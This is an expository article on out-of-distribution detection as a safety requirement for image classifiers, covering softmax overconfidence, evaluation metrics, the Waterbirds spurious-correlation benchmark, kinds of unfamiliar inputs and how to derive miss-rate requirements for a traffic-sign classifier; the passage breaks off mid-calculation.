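# Out-of-distribution detection as a safety requirement for deployed classifiers

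## Why a classifier answers inputs it was never trained for

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. It learns to do this from labelled examples, such as scans with their diagnoses or photographs of road signs with their names. Once it is deployed, nothing limits the inputs it receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car developed for the European market that encounters a Chinese road sign. Its classifier can choose only from European signs, so it will report one of them.

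An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes in the training data, and the system should refuse it. An *in-distribution* (ID) input belongs to one of those classes and comes from the training distribution. OOD detection allows a deployed system to recognise OOD inputs and avoid acting on the classifier's answer. It requires a separate mechanism because ordinary training gives a classifier no way to refuse an input.

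### Training and the forced choice

Consider a neural network that sorts photographs of birds into two classes, waterbird and landbird. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Developers usually set them by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). They define a loss $\ell$, a number that is large for a wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one, and search for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

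$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $x_i$ is a photograph and $y_i$ its label. Every term in the sum is for a photograph of a bird, so the network's response to a photograph of a boat does not affect the training loss. That response is a by-product of fitting the birds. The method assumes that future data share the distribution of the training data, as Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) state explicitly in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*.

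The network's last layer produces one real number per class, the *logit* $z_j$. The softmax function then turns the logits of all $C$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{C} e^{z_l}}$$

The $p_j$ are all positive and add up to 1. The network's answer is the class with the largest probability, and that probability is called the *confidence*.

A classifier trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds cannot answer "neither" when it is given a photo of a boat. The softmax makes the two class probabilities sum to 1, so anything that lowers the probability of landbird raises the probability of waterbird by the same amount, whether or not the boat looks like a waterbird. Confidence, the highest class probability, therefore cannot fall below 50% with two classes, or below $1/C$ with $C$ classes. The softmax also discards information that might have helped, because adding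 the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 5 and 3 give 88.1% and 11.9%, and so do logits of −5 and −7, although the second pair is low for both classes.

Bendale and Boult (2016) point out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that adding an "other" class has limited use, because developers can fill it with uninteresting things they know about but cannot collect examples of every possible unknown object. They propose replacing the softmax layer with OpenMax, which does not require the probabilities of the known classes to sum to 1. OpenMax estimates a probability for "unknown" from how far an input's activations lie from those typical of each class.

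### The closed world and the open one

The *closed-world assumption* is that the inputs a system meets in use come from the same distribution, and the same list of classes, as the training data ($D_{\text{test}} = D_{\text{train}}$). Hodge and colleagues observe that system developers often assume this. The usual way of testing a classifier also builds in the assumption, because developers train on one part of their dataset and measure accuracy on the rest. If the dataset contains only birds, high accuracy is good evidence that the classifier can handle the same kind of birds in the same sort of photograph, but it is no evidence about how the classifier handles boats.

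In the open world, the test stream mixes in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, writes it as $D_{\text{test}} = \{D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}}\}$, where $D_{\text{out}}$ holds the OOD inputs. Nothing marks them as OOD, and usually nobody knows in advance how many there will be. The system must detect them while still classifying the ID inputs correctly.

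An input is OOD in the sense used here only if the classifier's list of classes contains no correct answer for it, as with the boat. A landbird photographed at night is not OOD, even if every training picture was taken in daytime, because its correct class is still on the list. A change like this, which affects how inputs look but not their class, is called *covariate shift*.

### Why high confidence is no warning

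One might hope that an unfamiliar input would at least produce a low confidence, so that a simple cut-off would catch it. The smallest possible classifier is enough to show what is wrong with that hope. Take two classes and a linear model without bias terms, in which each logit is a weighted sum of the input's components, $z_j = w_j \cdot x$. The difference between the logits is then $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot x$, and the probability of the first class depends on this difference $d$ alone:

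$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Suppose some input $x$ gives a difference of 2, so the confidence is 88.1%. Doubling every component of the input doubles the difference to 4 and raises the confidence to 98.2%. At ten times the original input, the difference is 20 and the confidence is above 99.9999%. The scaled input may by then be far from anything in the training data, but the confidence still rises because it increases with distance from the boundary between the two classes, not with closeness to the training examples.

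Most of this carries over to deep networks. Many of them use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) starts from the known fact that such a network is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and that within each region $l$ the logits are $V^l x + a^l$, a linear model with constant offsets. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, a straight line from the origin through an input $x$ eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the network behaves like the linear example. The offsets stay fixed while the weighted sums keep growing, so the gap between the largest logit and the others widens and the confidence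 tends to 100%.

The theorem states that for almost any $x$, and for any $\epsilon > 0$ however small, some scaling factor $\alpha > 0$ gives the input $\alpha x$ a confidence of at least $1 - \epsilon$ in one of the classes. It has four conditions:

- The network must be piecewise affine. Fully connected, convolutional and residual layers qualify, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and max or average pooling.
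- No region's matrix $V^l$ may contain two identical rows. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this condition.
- "Almost any" leaves out a set of directions of measure zero, in which two logits tie for the fastest growth.
- Inputs must be free to grow without limit.

The last condition matters most in practice, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images. Hein and colleagues therefore tested images of random noise, scaling each one up until the network's confidence reached 99.9% and then projecting it back into the valid range of pixel values. For ordinary networks, the median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 on handwritten digits to 28.1 on house numbers. On each of the four datasets, at least 98.7% of the noise images still received a confidence above 95% after projection. A cut-off on confidence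 would have accepted nearly all of these valid, though artificial, images.

Rescaling the confidence afterwards does not help with the inputs in the theorem. A common correction divides all logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax, but logits that grow without limit still grow without limit after the division. Not all classifiers have this defect. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose output fades with distance from the training points, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes once an input is far enough away.

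### From open-set recognition to the softmax baseline

Computer vision researchers had encountered the problem before deep networks became standard. In July 2013 Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, separated two tasks that many had treated as one: classification, where the set of classes is given, and recognition, where a system knows only some classes among many more and "unknown" should always be a valid outcome. They attributed the problem to the way linear classifiers of the time divided the input space in two with a plane and assigned everything on one side to a class such as "dog", including regions far from any training example. In their illustration, a raccoon, absent from training, lands on the dog side. They called the resulting danger *open space risk* and suggested measuring it as the share of the volume labelled "dog" that lies far from known data.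 Their 1-vs-set machine added a second plane, so that the class occupied a slab instead of half the space.

Deep networks showed the same weakness more strikingly. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random and kept those the network classified with the highest confidence. In fewer than 50 generations, a network trained on handwritten digits gave 99.99% confidence to patterns that no person would read as digits. A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool with images that began as random pixels, and its median confidence was 21.59% after 20,000 generations. For images with regular, repeating patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. The researchers also retrained the digit network with an added class for fooling images, but the algorithm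 still produced new images that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

An optimiser made these pictures for the purpose, so they are little evidence of how often an ordinary unfamiliar input causes trouble. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested inputs that nobody had optimised: images from other datasets, text on other subjects, and plain noise. A digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. It used GELU, a smooth activation function that the ReLU theorem does not cover, so this kind of overconfidence is not peculiar to ReLU. But Hendrycks and Gimpel noticed that confidence on OOD inputs tended to be lower than on ID inputs that the network classified correctly. Even a score of 91% can therefore help identify an unfamiliar input if familiar digits mostly score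 higher. Their method, which ranks inputs by maximum softmax probability, became the standard baseline for later work.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

The baseline follows a general scheme in which the system computes a *detection score* $S(x)$ for each input, with higher scores for inputs that look in-distribution. The system accepts the input if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a *threshold*, and refuses it otherwise. Other scores use the logits directly or the network's internal features, but the system compares them with a threshold in the same way.

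A *miss* is an OOD input that the detector accepts, as when the system acts on the label "waterbird" for the boat. A *false refusal* is an ID input that the detector rejects. Raising the threshold reduces misses but increases false refusals, so a miss rate is meaningful only alongside the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

Researchers therefore fix one and report the other. *FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID inputs. It is the miss rate at a false refusal rate of 5%, and lower is better. The letters stand for "false positive rate", which invites a mistake. An engineer who thinks of the detector as an alarm will take a positive to be an alarm and a false positive to be a false alarm. This literature uses the opposite convention and counts ID as the positive class:

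| | Detector accepts | Detector refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **ID input** | Correct ("true positive") | False refusal ("false negative") |
| **OOD input** | Miss ("false positive") | Correct ("true negative") |

A "false positive" is thus an OOD input that the detector accepts, which is the more dangerous error in most safety applications. Some papers reverse this definition. Regmi writes that a lower FPR reflects fewer ID samples misclassified as OOD, but that describes false refusals. At this threshold, the false refusal rate is 5% for every detector by construction. The FPR95 values in his results range from under 30% to over 90%, so they follow the usual convention despite the wording. A reader who copied his sentence into a specification would limit the wrong error.

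The other standard measure, *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so it is 50% at chance and 100% with perfect separation. For example, if four ID inputs score 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and two OOD inputs score 0.97 and 0.70, the ID input scores higher in five of the eight pairs, and the AUROC is 62.5%. Hendrycks and Gimpel show that this value is the same whichever class is called positive, so the confusion over names doesn't affect it.

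However, AUROC can make a detector look better than it is, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no one would use. Hein and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on pictures of house numbers. Using softmax confidence as the score gave an AUROC of 85.0%, which falls in the band that Hendrycks and Gimpel label "Good" on an informal scale they call debatable. The FPR95 was 78.3%. At that threshold, given 10,000 ID inputs and 100 such OOD inputs, the detector would reject about 500 of the ID inputs and accept about 78 of the OOD inputs.

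### Birds and their backgrounds

Later work has shown that the result of such a test depends heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. In Regmi's comparison, the softmax baseline had an FPR95 of 29.9% for a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over unrelated image datasets. The FPR95 was 60.4% for a network trained on birds and tested on pictures with familiar backgrounds but unknown content. The two networks differ in more than their test inputs, so the background does not account for the whole gap, but other experiments also point to the background as a cause.

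*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) describes an image as a combination of two kinds of features. *Invariant features*, such as the shape of a bird's beak and claws, make an input a member of its class wherever it appears. *Environmental features* do not determine the class but may accompany it in the training data. Many photographs of waterbirds show water, yet a duck on a lawn is still a waterbird. A *spurious correlation* is a link between an environmental feature and a class that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) does not discourage a classifier from relying on such a link, because using the background lowers the average loss if the background predicts the label.

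Waterbirds is the standard dataset for studying this effect. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from one photograph collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, onto backgrounds from another, Places. The two labels and two backgrounds form four groups. In the training set, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. Another 1,199 images are used for validation and 5,794 for testing, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and the balance between groups differs across the sets. The training data also differs between versions of Waterbirds. Ming and colleagues use versions in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each kind of bird appears on its matching background, and results from different versions are not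 directly comparable.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network on Waterbirds by empirical risk minimization (ERM). It classified every training image correctly and reached 97.3% average accuracy on the test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. All of those images show birds, so every error mistakes one known class for the other. Ming and colleagues then took networks trained on Waterbirds and showed them scenes of water and land that contained neither kind of bird. On average, the networks classified 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds.

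## Sorting unfamiliar inputs into three kinds

A classifier trained only to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds should reject photos of an indoor cat and an empty lake, because both are out-of-distribution (OOD). The lake is harder to detect because it contains water, which a network trained on the Waterbirds dataset tends to associate with waterbirds, while the cat's living room has no such cue. Researchers therefore divide OOD inputs by what they share with the training data, so that a test can include both hard and easy cases.

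### An input as a function of two parts

Ming and colleagues model an input $x$ as

$$x = \tau(z_{\text{inv}}, z_e)$$

where $z_{\text{inv}}$ stands for the invariant features, which depend on the class label $y$, and $z_e$ for the environmental features, which depend on the environment $e$. The function $\tau$ combines the two into pixels. In Waterbirds, the set of labels is $\mathcal{Y}$ = {waterbird, landbird} and the set of environments is $\mathcal{E}$ = {water, land}. A camera records only pixels, so nobody observes $z_{\text{inv}}$ or $z_e$ directly. The split is an assumption about how images arise, and a program cannot simply read it off a photograph.

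In-distribution data are the inputs from all the training environments combined. A duck on a lawn is rare in Waterbirds but still in-distribution, because both the class and the environment occur in the training set.

An OOD input has a label $\bar{Y}$ that is not in $\mathcal{Y}$. Ming and colleagues distinguish two types by their environment:

- *Spurious OOD* is $x = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_e)$, an unknown class in a training environment. Their example is a boat on water.
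- *Non-spurious* or *conventional OOD* is $x = \tau(z_{\bar{Y}}, z_{\bar{e}})$ with $\bar{e} \notin \mathcal{E}$, an unknown class in an environment absent from training. Their example is an indoor cat.

The word "spurious" refers to the correlation that the classifier may have learned between water and waterbirds. There is nothing spurious about the boat.

Regmi (2024), in *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection*, kept this division and added a further kind for unknown classes that resemble known ones. The retitled version, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, has the same definitions. Let $\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}}$ be the set of invariant features of the known classes and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of training environments. Let $\mathcal{X}'_{\text{inv}}$ and $\mathcal{E}'$ be other sets of invariant features and environments that have nothing in common with them:

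$$\mathcal{X}_{\text{inv}} \cap \mathcal{X}'_{\text{inv}} = \emptyset, \qquad \mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{E}' = \emptyset$$

Writing $\psi$ for the function that combines the parts, Regmi defines the three kinds as follows:

- Conventional OOD: $x = \psi(x'_{\text{inv}}, e')$
- Spurious OOD: $x = \psi(x'_{\text{inv}}, e)$
- Fine-grained OOD: either of these, if also $x'_{\text{inv}} \sim x_{\text{inv}}$

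The sign $\sim$ means that the unknown class has invariant features similar to those of a known class. Regmi's example for Waterbirds is a hen, which he counts as belonging to neither trained class.

### A grid instead of a list

Every OOD input in the model is either conventional or spurious, and none is both, because no environment can be in both $\mathcal{E}$ and $\mathcal{E}'$. Whether an input is fine-grained OOD depends only on how close its unknown class is to a known one, not on the environment, so every fine-grained input is also either conventional or spurious. Someone sorting test images into three folders would therefore have to put each hen in two of them to record both facts about it.

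Regmi reports fine-grained, spurious and conventional results as separate benchmarks, but these kinds can easily overlap in his experiments. For the fine-grained tests, he trains on 90 categories of aircraft and treats 10 others as unknown. He also trains on 150 categories of car and treats 46 others as unknown. The unknown aircraft presumably stand on the same sort of runway as the known ones. If so, they are spurious as well as fine-grained by his formulas, and a poor result could come from either property.

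A grid avoids the double counting. The columns give the surroundings and the rows give the object, here for a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds:

| | Surroundings seen in training | New surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| **Known class** | In-distribution: a duck on a lake | Covariate shift: a duck in a kitchen |
| **Unknown class that resembles a known one** | Spurious and fine-grained: a hen on a lakeshore | Conventional and fine-grained: a hen in a kitchen |
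| **Unknown class that resembles none** | Spurious: a boat on a lake | Conventional: an indoor cat |
| **No object** | Spurious: an empty lake | Conventional: an empty kitchen |

The system should normally answer in the top row and refuse in every other row, whatever the surroundings. The surroundings affect how hard this is. With the indoor cat, both the animal and the room differ from the training data, and a detector that responds to either may catch it. With the boat on a lake, only the boat differs, and Ming and colleagues found that every score they tried missed spurious inputs more often than conventional ones. A hen in a kitchen has a familiar shape in a strange place. When the hen is on a lakeshore, the setting is familiar too, and the shape is not very strange, so under the model this cell should be the hardest.

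The formulas require a label $\bar{Y}$ for an unknown class, but the empty lake has no object to label. The simplest fix is to count "no class" as one more unknown class. Ming and colleagues also define spurious OOD in words, as an input with the environmental features but without the invariant ones, and the lake fits that definition. Their experiments follow the verbal definition. The spurious test images for Waterbirds are scenes of land and water, and those for a classifier that sorts portraits into grey and non-grey hair are pictures of bald men.

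### Known classes in new surroundings

The duck in the kitchen is $\psi(x_{\text{inv}}, e')$, a case of covariate shift, and the classifier should normally answer. Neither set of definitions names this combination because it is not OOD in their sense. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, likewise treats such inputs as in-distribution, because a blurred image of a dog still shows a dog.

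An ordinary test cannot show whether a detector wrongly refuses shifted images of known classes, because all its valid images come from the same source as the training images. A *full-spectrum* test adds such shifted images and counts them as valid. *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) lists three datasets that supply the added images for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of the ImageNet photograph collection: ImageNet-C for corruptions such as blur, ImageNet-R for other styles of rendering, and ImageNet-V2 for natural variation.

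Detectors do much worse on such tests. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, report results for more than twenty detectors. The energy score combines all the logits instead of using the largest softmax probability. Its average AUROC fell from 87.5% in the standard ImageNet-200 test to 59.0% in the full-spectrum test, and its FPR95 rose from 45.0% to 80.3%. ASH, which prunes and rescales the network's internal activations before scoring, had the best AUROC in the full-spectrum test at 67.2%, down from 90.5% in the standard test.

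The averages understate the trouble with the shifted images. AUROC compares inputs in pairs, so if a share $w$ of the valid inputs is ordinary and the rest is shifted,

$$A_{\text{full}} = w\,A_{\text{ordinary}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{shifted}}$$

For the energy score, $A_{\text{full}}$ is 59.0% and $A_{\text{ordinary}}$ is 87.5%, so the value for the shifted images alone must be below 59.0%, whatever proportion of the full set they make up. FPR95 also rises, because the tester must lower the threshold to accept 95% of a set that includes blurred and redrawn images, and the lower threshold accepts more unknown objects.

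Guglielmo and Masana compared 23 detectors in a full-spectrum setting. On SSB-Hard, a test set of classes close in meaning to the known ones, 15 of the detectors had an AUROC below 50%, which is worse than chance.

This is partly because many scores depend as much on how an image looks as on its class. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that corrupted images from ImageNet-C tended to score lower than images of new classes, so a threshold strict enough to exclude the new classes would exclude even more of the corrupted but valid images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used an older benchmark based on handwritten digits to test a score intended to measure covariate shift, computed from the statistics of a network's early layers. The score was nearly perfect and beat all the earlier methods, so success on that benchmark was not evidence that a detector could recognise an unknown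 class. The earlier methods were also nearly perfect on it, but they performed far worse once the researchers added shifted valid images.

### Scoring an object by its parts

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) tried to build a score that is robust to odd appearances but sensitive to small differences between classes. They used CLIP, a network that turns images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the text describes the image. The standard CLIP-based score, *maximum concept matching* (MCM), compares the image with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a duck", passes the similarities through a softmax and takes the largest result.

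The component-based method, CoOD, adds the parts of the object. A language model first lists the visible parts of each class. For an input image, the method locates each part and blurs everything outside it, then uses CLIP to estimate how well the remaining region matches the name of the part. For class $y$ with the set of parts $\mathcal{P}_y$, this gives

$$\text{CSS}_y(x) = P(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_y} P(p \mid x_{yp})$$

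where $x_{yp}$ is the image with only part $p$ left sharp. If the class probability is 0.8 and three parts receive 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the average over the parts is 0.6 and the score is 0.48. The badly matched part has pulled the score down, although the image as a whole resembles the class. The method takes the highest value over all classes. A second score measures whether the parts are in a plausible arrangement, by matching points on them to points in a small set of stored training images and checking how well the two layouts align. CoOD is a weighted sum of the two scores and needs no retraining of CLIP.

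In one test, Liu and colleagues used only shifted images of 314 known ImageNet classes: drawings, sketches, unusual photographs and a newly collected test set. The OOD inputs were ordinary photographs of the other 686 classes. CoOD had an AUROC of 79.6%, compared with 66.3% for MCM. It also had a lower FPR95, 58.1% compared with 80.0%, but still accepted more than half of the unknown objects at that threshold. This test is harsher than a usual full-spectrum test, in which only some of the valid images are shifted. An image's appearance is misleading here because the unknown objects are the ones in ordinary photographs.

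MCM had reached 90.2% and CoOD 96.2% in an ordinary ImageNet test, but with different OOD images, so the shift may not explain all of the drop. Another of their experiments isolates the effect of the shift better. They kept the OOD images fixed and took the valid images of 104 classes first from ImageNet and then from ObjectNet, a collection with unusual viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds. MCM's AUROC fell from 93.6% to 89.3% and CoOD's from 97.3% to 93.6%, while that of the energy score computed from CLIP rose from 81.3% to 92.8%, moving it from far behind MCM to ahead of it. A ranking of detectors from a standard test may therefore not hold under the conditions a system meets in use.

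The present version of CoOD is also too slow for most live video. It processed 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM on the same graphics card.

### When to refuse a known class

The argument for answering depends on the classifier getting shifted inputs right, which often nobody has checked. Even on Waterbirds, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained was often wrong on its worst group, although both the class and the background in that group occurred in training. There is little reason to expect it to do better with a kitchen background, which did not occur in training.

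The choice depends on the cost of each outcome. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $W$ and a refusal costs $R$, with $R$ smaller than $W$. If the classifier's accuracy on a certain kind of shifted input is $a$, answering costs $(1-a)W$ on average, and it is the better choice when

$$a > 1 - \frac{R}{W}$$

If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a refusal, a classifier should answer an unfamiliar input only when its accuracy on inputs of that kind exceeds 90%. If that accuracy is unknown, a cautious operator has good reason to have the classifier refuse until someone has measured it.

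Researchers have disagreed about whether covariate-shifted inputs count as OOD. According to *ImageNet-OOD*, the evaluation of the 2020 detector Generalized ODIN counted all of them as OOD, while later work counted all of them as in-distribution because classifiers ought to generalise. The paper also describes a middle course, *failure detection*, which counts a shifted input as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly. A detector is then not penalised for refusing a blurred photograph of a dog that the classifier would have called a cat. This comes closest to what a safety engineer wants, but whether an input should be refused then depends on the particular classifier. After retraining, a photograph that should have been refused may become one that should be accepted.

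### Problems with the definitions

The formulas require someone to choose the invariant features first, and the choice depends on the task. Ming and colleagues treat gender as the environment in the hair-colour experiment, but for a classifier of gender, the same feature would define the class. The wording of the class list matters just as much. If "landbird" means the species in the training collection, a hen is OOD. If it means any bird that lives on land, the classifier is right to call a hen a landbird, and refusing it is an error. ImageNet has separate classes for "cup" and "coffee mug", though many people would accept either word for the same object. In one of their tests, Liu and colleagues treat each of these classes in turn as known and the other as unknown.

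Regmi's training method leaves the choice to the network. It computes how strongly each pixel affects the logit $z_c$ of the correct class,

$$G = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}$$

and treats the pixels with the largest values as the invariant ones. Regmi states that these are the pixels of the object, and the altered images he prints do show changes to the birds. But a network that relies on water to recognise waterbirds may have large gradients on the water, and the method would then mark the background as invariant. He acknowledges a related weakness, that early in training the network does not yet understand the classes well enough to produce true outliers. The procedure is a reasonable way to make training images. It cannot settle what belongs to a class, because the network's reliance on the wrong features is the fault under investigation.

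Even a full list of an object's parts may not be enough to decide whether an image is OOD. Liu and colleagues used an image generator to make objects with one part in an impossible position, and count these as OOD. MCM scored 54.5% on this test and CoOD scored 94.2%. Whether a cup with a misplaced handle is still a cup depends on whether the arrangement of parts is an invariant feature. Someone who thinks it isn't would call the picture a covariate shift and want the classifier to answer.

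The definition of fine-grained OOD uses the sign $\sim$ without specifying a distance measure or a cut-off. Regmi remarks that the difference between a fine-grained OOD input and the known classes can be as subtle as the difference between two known classes. This suggests treating an unknown class as fine-grained if it is at least as close to some known class as the known classes are to each other. This rule works well for 90 categories of aircraft, which differ in small details, but badly for a classifier that separates cats from trucks, because those classes are so far apart that a horse, and perhaps a sofa, would count as fine-grained. The answer also depends on whether one measures closeness by a biological family tree, a network's features or how often people confuse the two classes.

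Environments pose a different problem because real ones overlap. A harbour has water, like the training pictures, but also concrete and cranes. A photograph can share its background with the training data and differ in lighting, or the reverse. The requirement $\mathcal{E} \cap \mathcal{E}' = \emptyset$ then fails, and "conventional" and "spurious" become two ends of a scale rather than separate kinds.

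Published test sets show this ambiguity. For Waterbirds, Regmi's conventional OOD images include scenes from SUN and pictures of wild species from iNaturalist. Some of these must show land or water, which would make them spurious by his definition. Ming and colleagues counted both iSUN, another set of scenes, and house numbers as non-spurious. In their experiments with 70% of each kind of bird on its matching background, the FPR95 was 43.2% for iSUN and 25.5% for house numbers. They attribute the gap to scenes being more similar to the training images. A tester can reduce the ambiguity by naming the shared feature, as in "unknown objects on water", instead of writing only "spurious".

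The requirement that known and unknown classes share no invariant features is also stronger than it looks, because it makes a perfect detector possible in principle if the image preserves those features. But a distant hen in fog may produce nearly the same pixels as a distant grouse. When the image has lost the difference between two classes, no detector can separate them, and some misses or false refusals are unavoidable.

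### Near and far, semantic and covariate

Many benchmarks use the labels *near-OOD* and *far-OOD*, which Guglielmo and Masana explain as semantic distance from the known classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs of everyday things. The far sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures. Nearness resembles the fine-grained condition but is coarser, because each label applies to a whole dataset. CIFAR-100 contains pickup trucks, which resemble the trucks in CIFAR-10, and apples, which resemble nothing in it. The labels also don't account for the surroundings. A boat on a lake and an indoor cat could both count as far from a set of bird classes, although the boat is harder to detect.

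The division into *semantic* and *covariate* shift matches the grid better. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) defines semantic shift as the appearance of new classes and contrasts it with covariate shift. In these terms, a boat on a lake is only a semantic shift, a duck in a kitchen is only a covariate shift, and an indoor cat is both. However, the paper counts covariate-shifted inputs as OOD, so a detector that finds OOD inputs in this sense may reject a duck in a kitchen even though its class is known.

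They also argue that one detection score cannot tell types of shift apart. Their proof relies on many different inputs receiving the same score. Moving probability between inputs with equal scores changes the input distribution but not the distribution of scores. Doing this in two different ways produces two new distributions that no test based on the score alone can distinguish from each other or from the original. In their experiments with CIFAR-10, common detectors separated most kinds of altered or foreign images from the normal ones, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily.

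The proof shows that such distributions exist for any score that meets its mild conditions, but it does not show that ducks in kitchens and hens in kitchens must be among them. To accept the duck and reject the hen, a system needs a score that depends on the bird and not on the kitchen, and the proof does not rule out such a score. The full-spectrum results suggest that the scores now in common use are far from meeting this requirement.

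## Writing the safety requirement

A requirement such as "the classifier shall have a robust OOD detector" gives developers no target and testers nothing to measure. Hodge and colleagues recommend specifying a number instead, such as a maximum error rate. Safety engineers find that number by working backwards from the harm they want to prevent, and most of the steps concern the whole system and its surroundings, not just the classifier.

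### From a harm to the inputs that could cause it

Suppose a car built for the European market reads speed-limit signs and adjusts its speed to them. The harm is a collision. The *hazard*, the system condition that can lead to the harm, is that the car drives much faster than the road allows. The engineers trace which components could cause this and derive requirements for each component from those on the whole car. The sign classifier could cause the hazard by accepting something that is not one of its signs and reporting a high speed limit.

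The engineers also have to state the car's *operational design domain* (ODD), which is the set of conditions in which they intend it to work. For this car, the ODD might be public roads in the European Union, by day or night, with rain up to a stated intensity. Any claim that the car is safe applies only within the ODD. If a fully automated car may drive anywhere, its ODD is the whole world, so its developers cannot exclude any conditions.

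They can then ask which unfamiliar inputs could lead to the hazard. Candidates include a round advertisement on a pole, the speed sticker on the back of a lorry, and a sign introduced after the developers collected their training images. For each one, they ask which label the classifier might give it and what the car would then do. If the classifier labels the advertisement "120" in a village, the car speeds up. If it labels the same advertisement "30" on a motorway, the car brakes for no reason, which is a separate hazard that needs its own analysis.

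### Outside the domain, outside the data, or badly learned

Hodge and colleagues picture the ODD as a region of all the inputs that the world could produce, and the part that the model represents as a smaller region inside it. They use a traffic-sign detector to show three ways in which this can go wrong:

- *The input is outside the ODD.* A European car encounters a Chinese sign. More European training data would not help, so the car has to refuse the sign, or the developers have to extend the ODD to China.
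- *The input is inside the ODD, but the data do not cover it properly.* A rare European sign appears in only a few training images, so the model may not learn it. The developers can collect more images or narrow the ODD.
- *The data cover the input, but the model has learned it badly.* The developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model never learned one particular sign. They need to train it differently and test each sign separately, because a good average can hide one bad class.

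The review counts all three as OOD in a broad sense. In the narrower sense used so far, an input is OOD only if the classifier's list of classes has no correct answer for it. The rare sign and the badly learned sign are both on the list, so misclassifying either is an ordinary error. But a European sign with no training images has no class, so it is OOD even though the car is on a road it was built for.

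A requirement that covers only "inputs from outside the ODD" would therefore leave out the new European sign, the advertisement, the lorry sticker and most spurious OOD inputs, whose surroundings are familiar. These inputs also need a different safeguard from those outside the ODD. A car can tell from its satellite position that it is in China and stop relying on its sign classifier without examining any signs. That check would miss the same Chinese sign outside a restaurant in Rotterdam, which only a detector that responds to the sign itself can catch.

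Engineers also cannot assume that a car will stay where its designers intended. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads and imported to the United Kingdom, where the vehicles, weather and road layout all differ. A position check is a simple way to guard against such cases, but it does not replace the detector.

The badly learned sign is hard for a detector to catch because it may look just like hundreds of training images. Hodge and colleagues distinguish *filters*, which are detectors built into the classifier, from *wrappers*, which are separate algorithms placed around it. They note that developers can tailor a wrapper to find familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. But a wrapper that reads the classifier's internal features may fail on the same inputs as the classifier, so engineers should not assume the two are independent just because they are separate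 programs.

### Sharing out the tolerable misses

Once the engineers have grouped the unfamiliar inputs by kind, they can estimate how often the hazard would occur:

$$H = \sum_k \lambda_k\, m_k\, d_k$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is how often the car meets OOD inputs of kind $k$, $m_k$ is the detector's miss rate for that kind, and $d_k$ is the probability that a missed input leads to the hazard, allowing for corrections from the digital map and the driver. The total $H$ must stay below the tolerable rate set in the safety analysis.

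It is tempting to skip the sum and set one limit on the average miss rate. Suppose the limit is 12%. In the test set, 90% of the OOD inputs are conventional and the detector misses 5% of them. The other 10% are spurious and it misses 74% of those. Gaps of this size do occur in published tests. The average is

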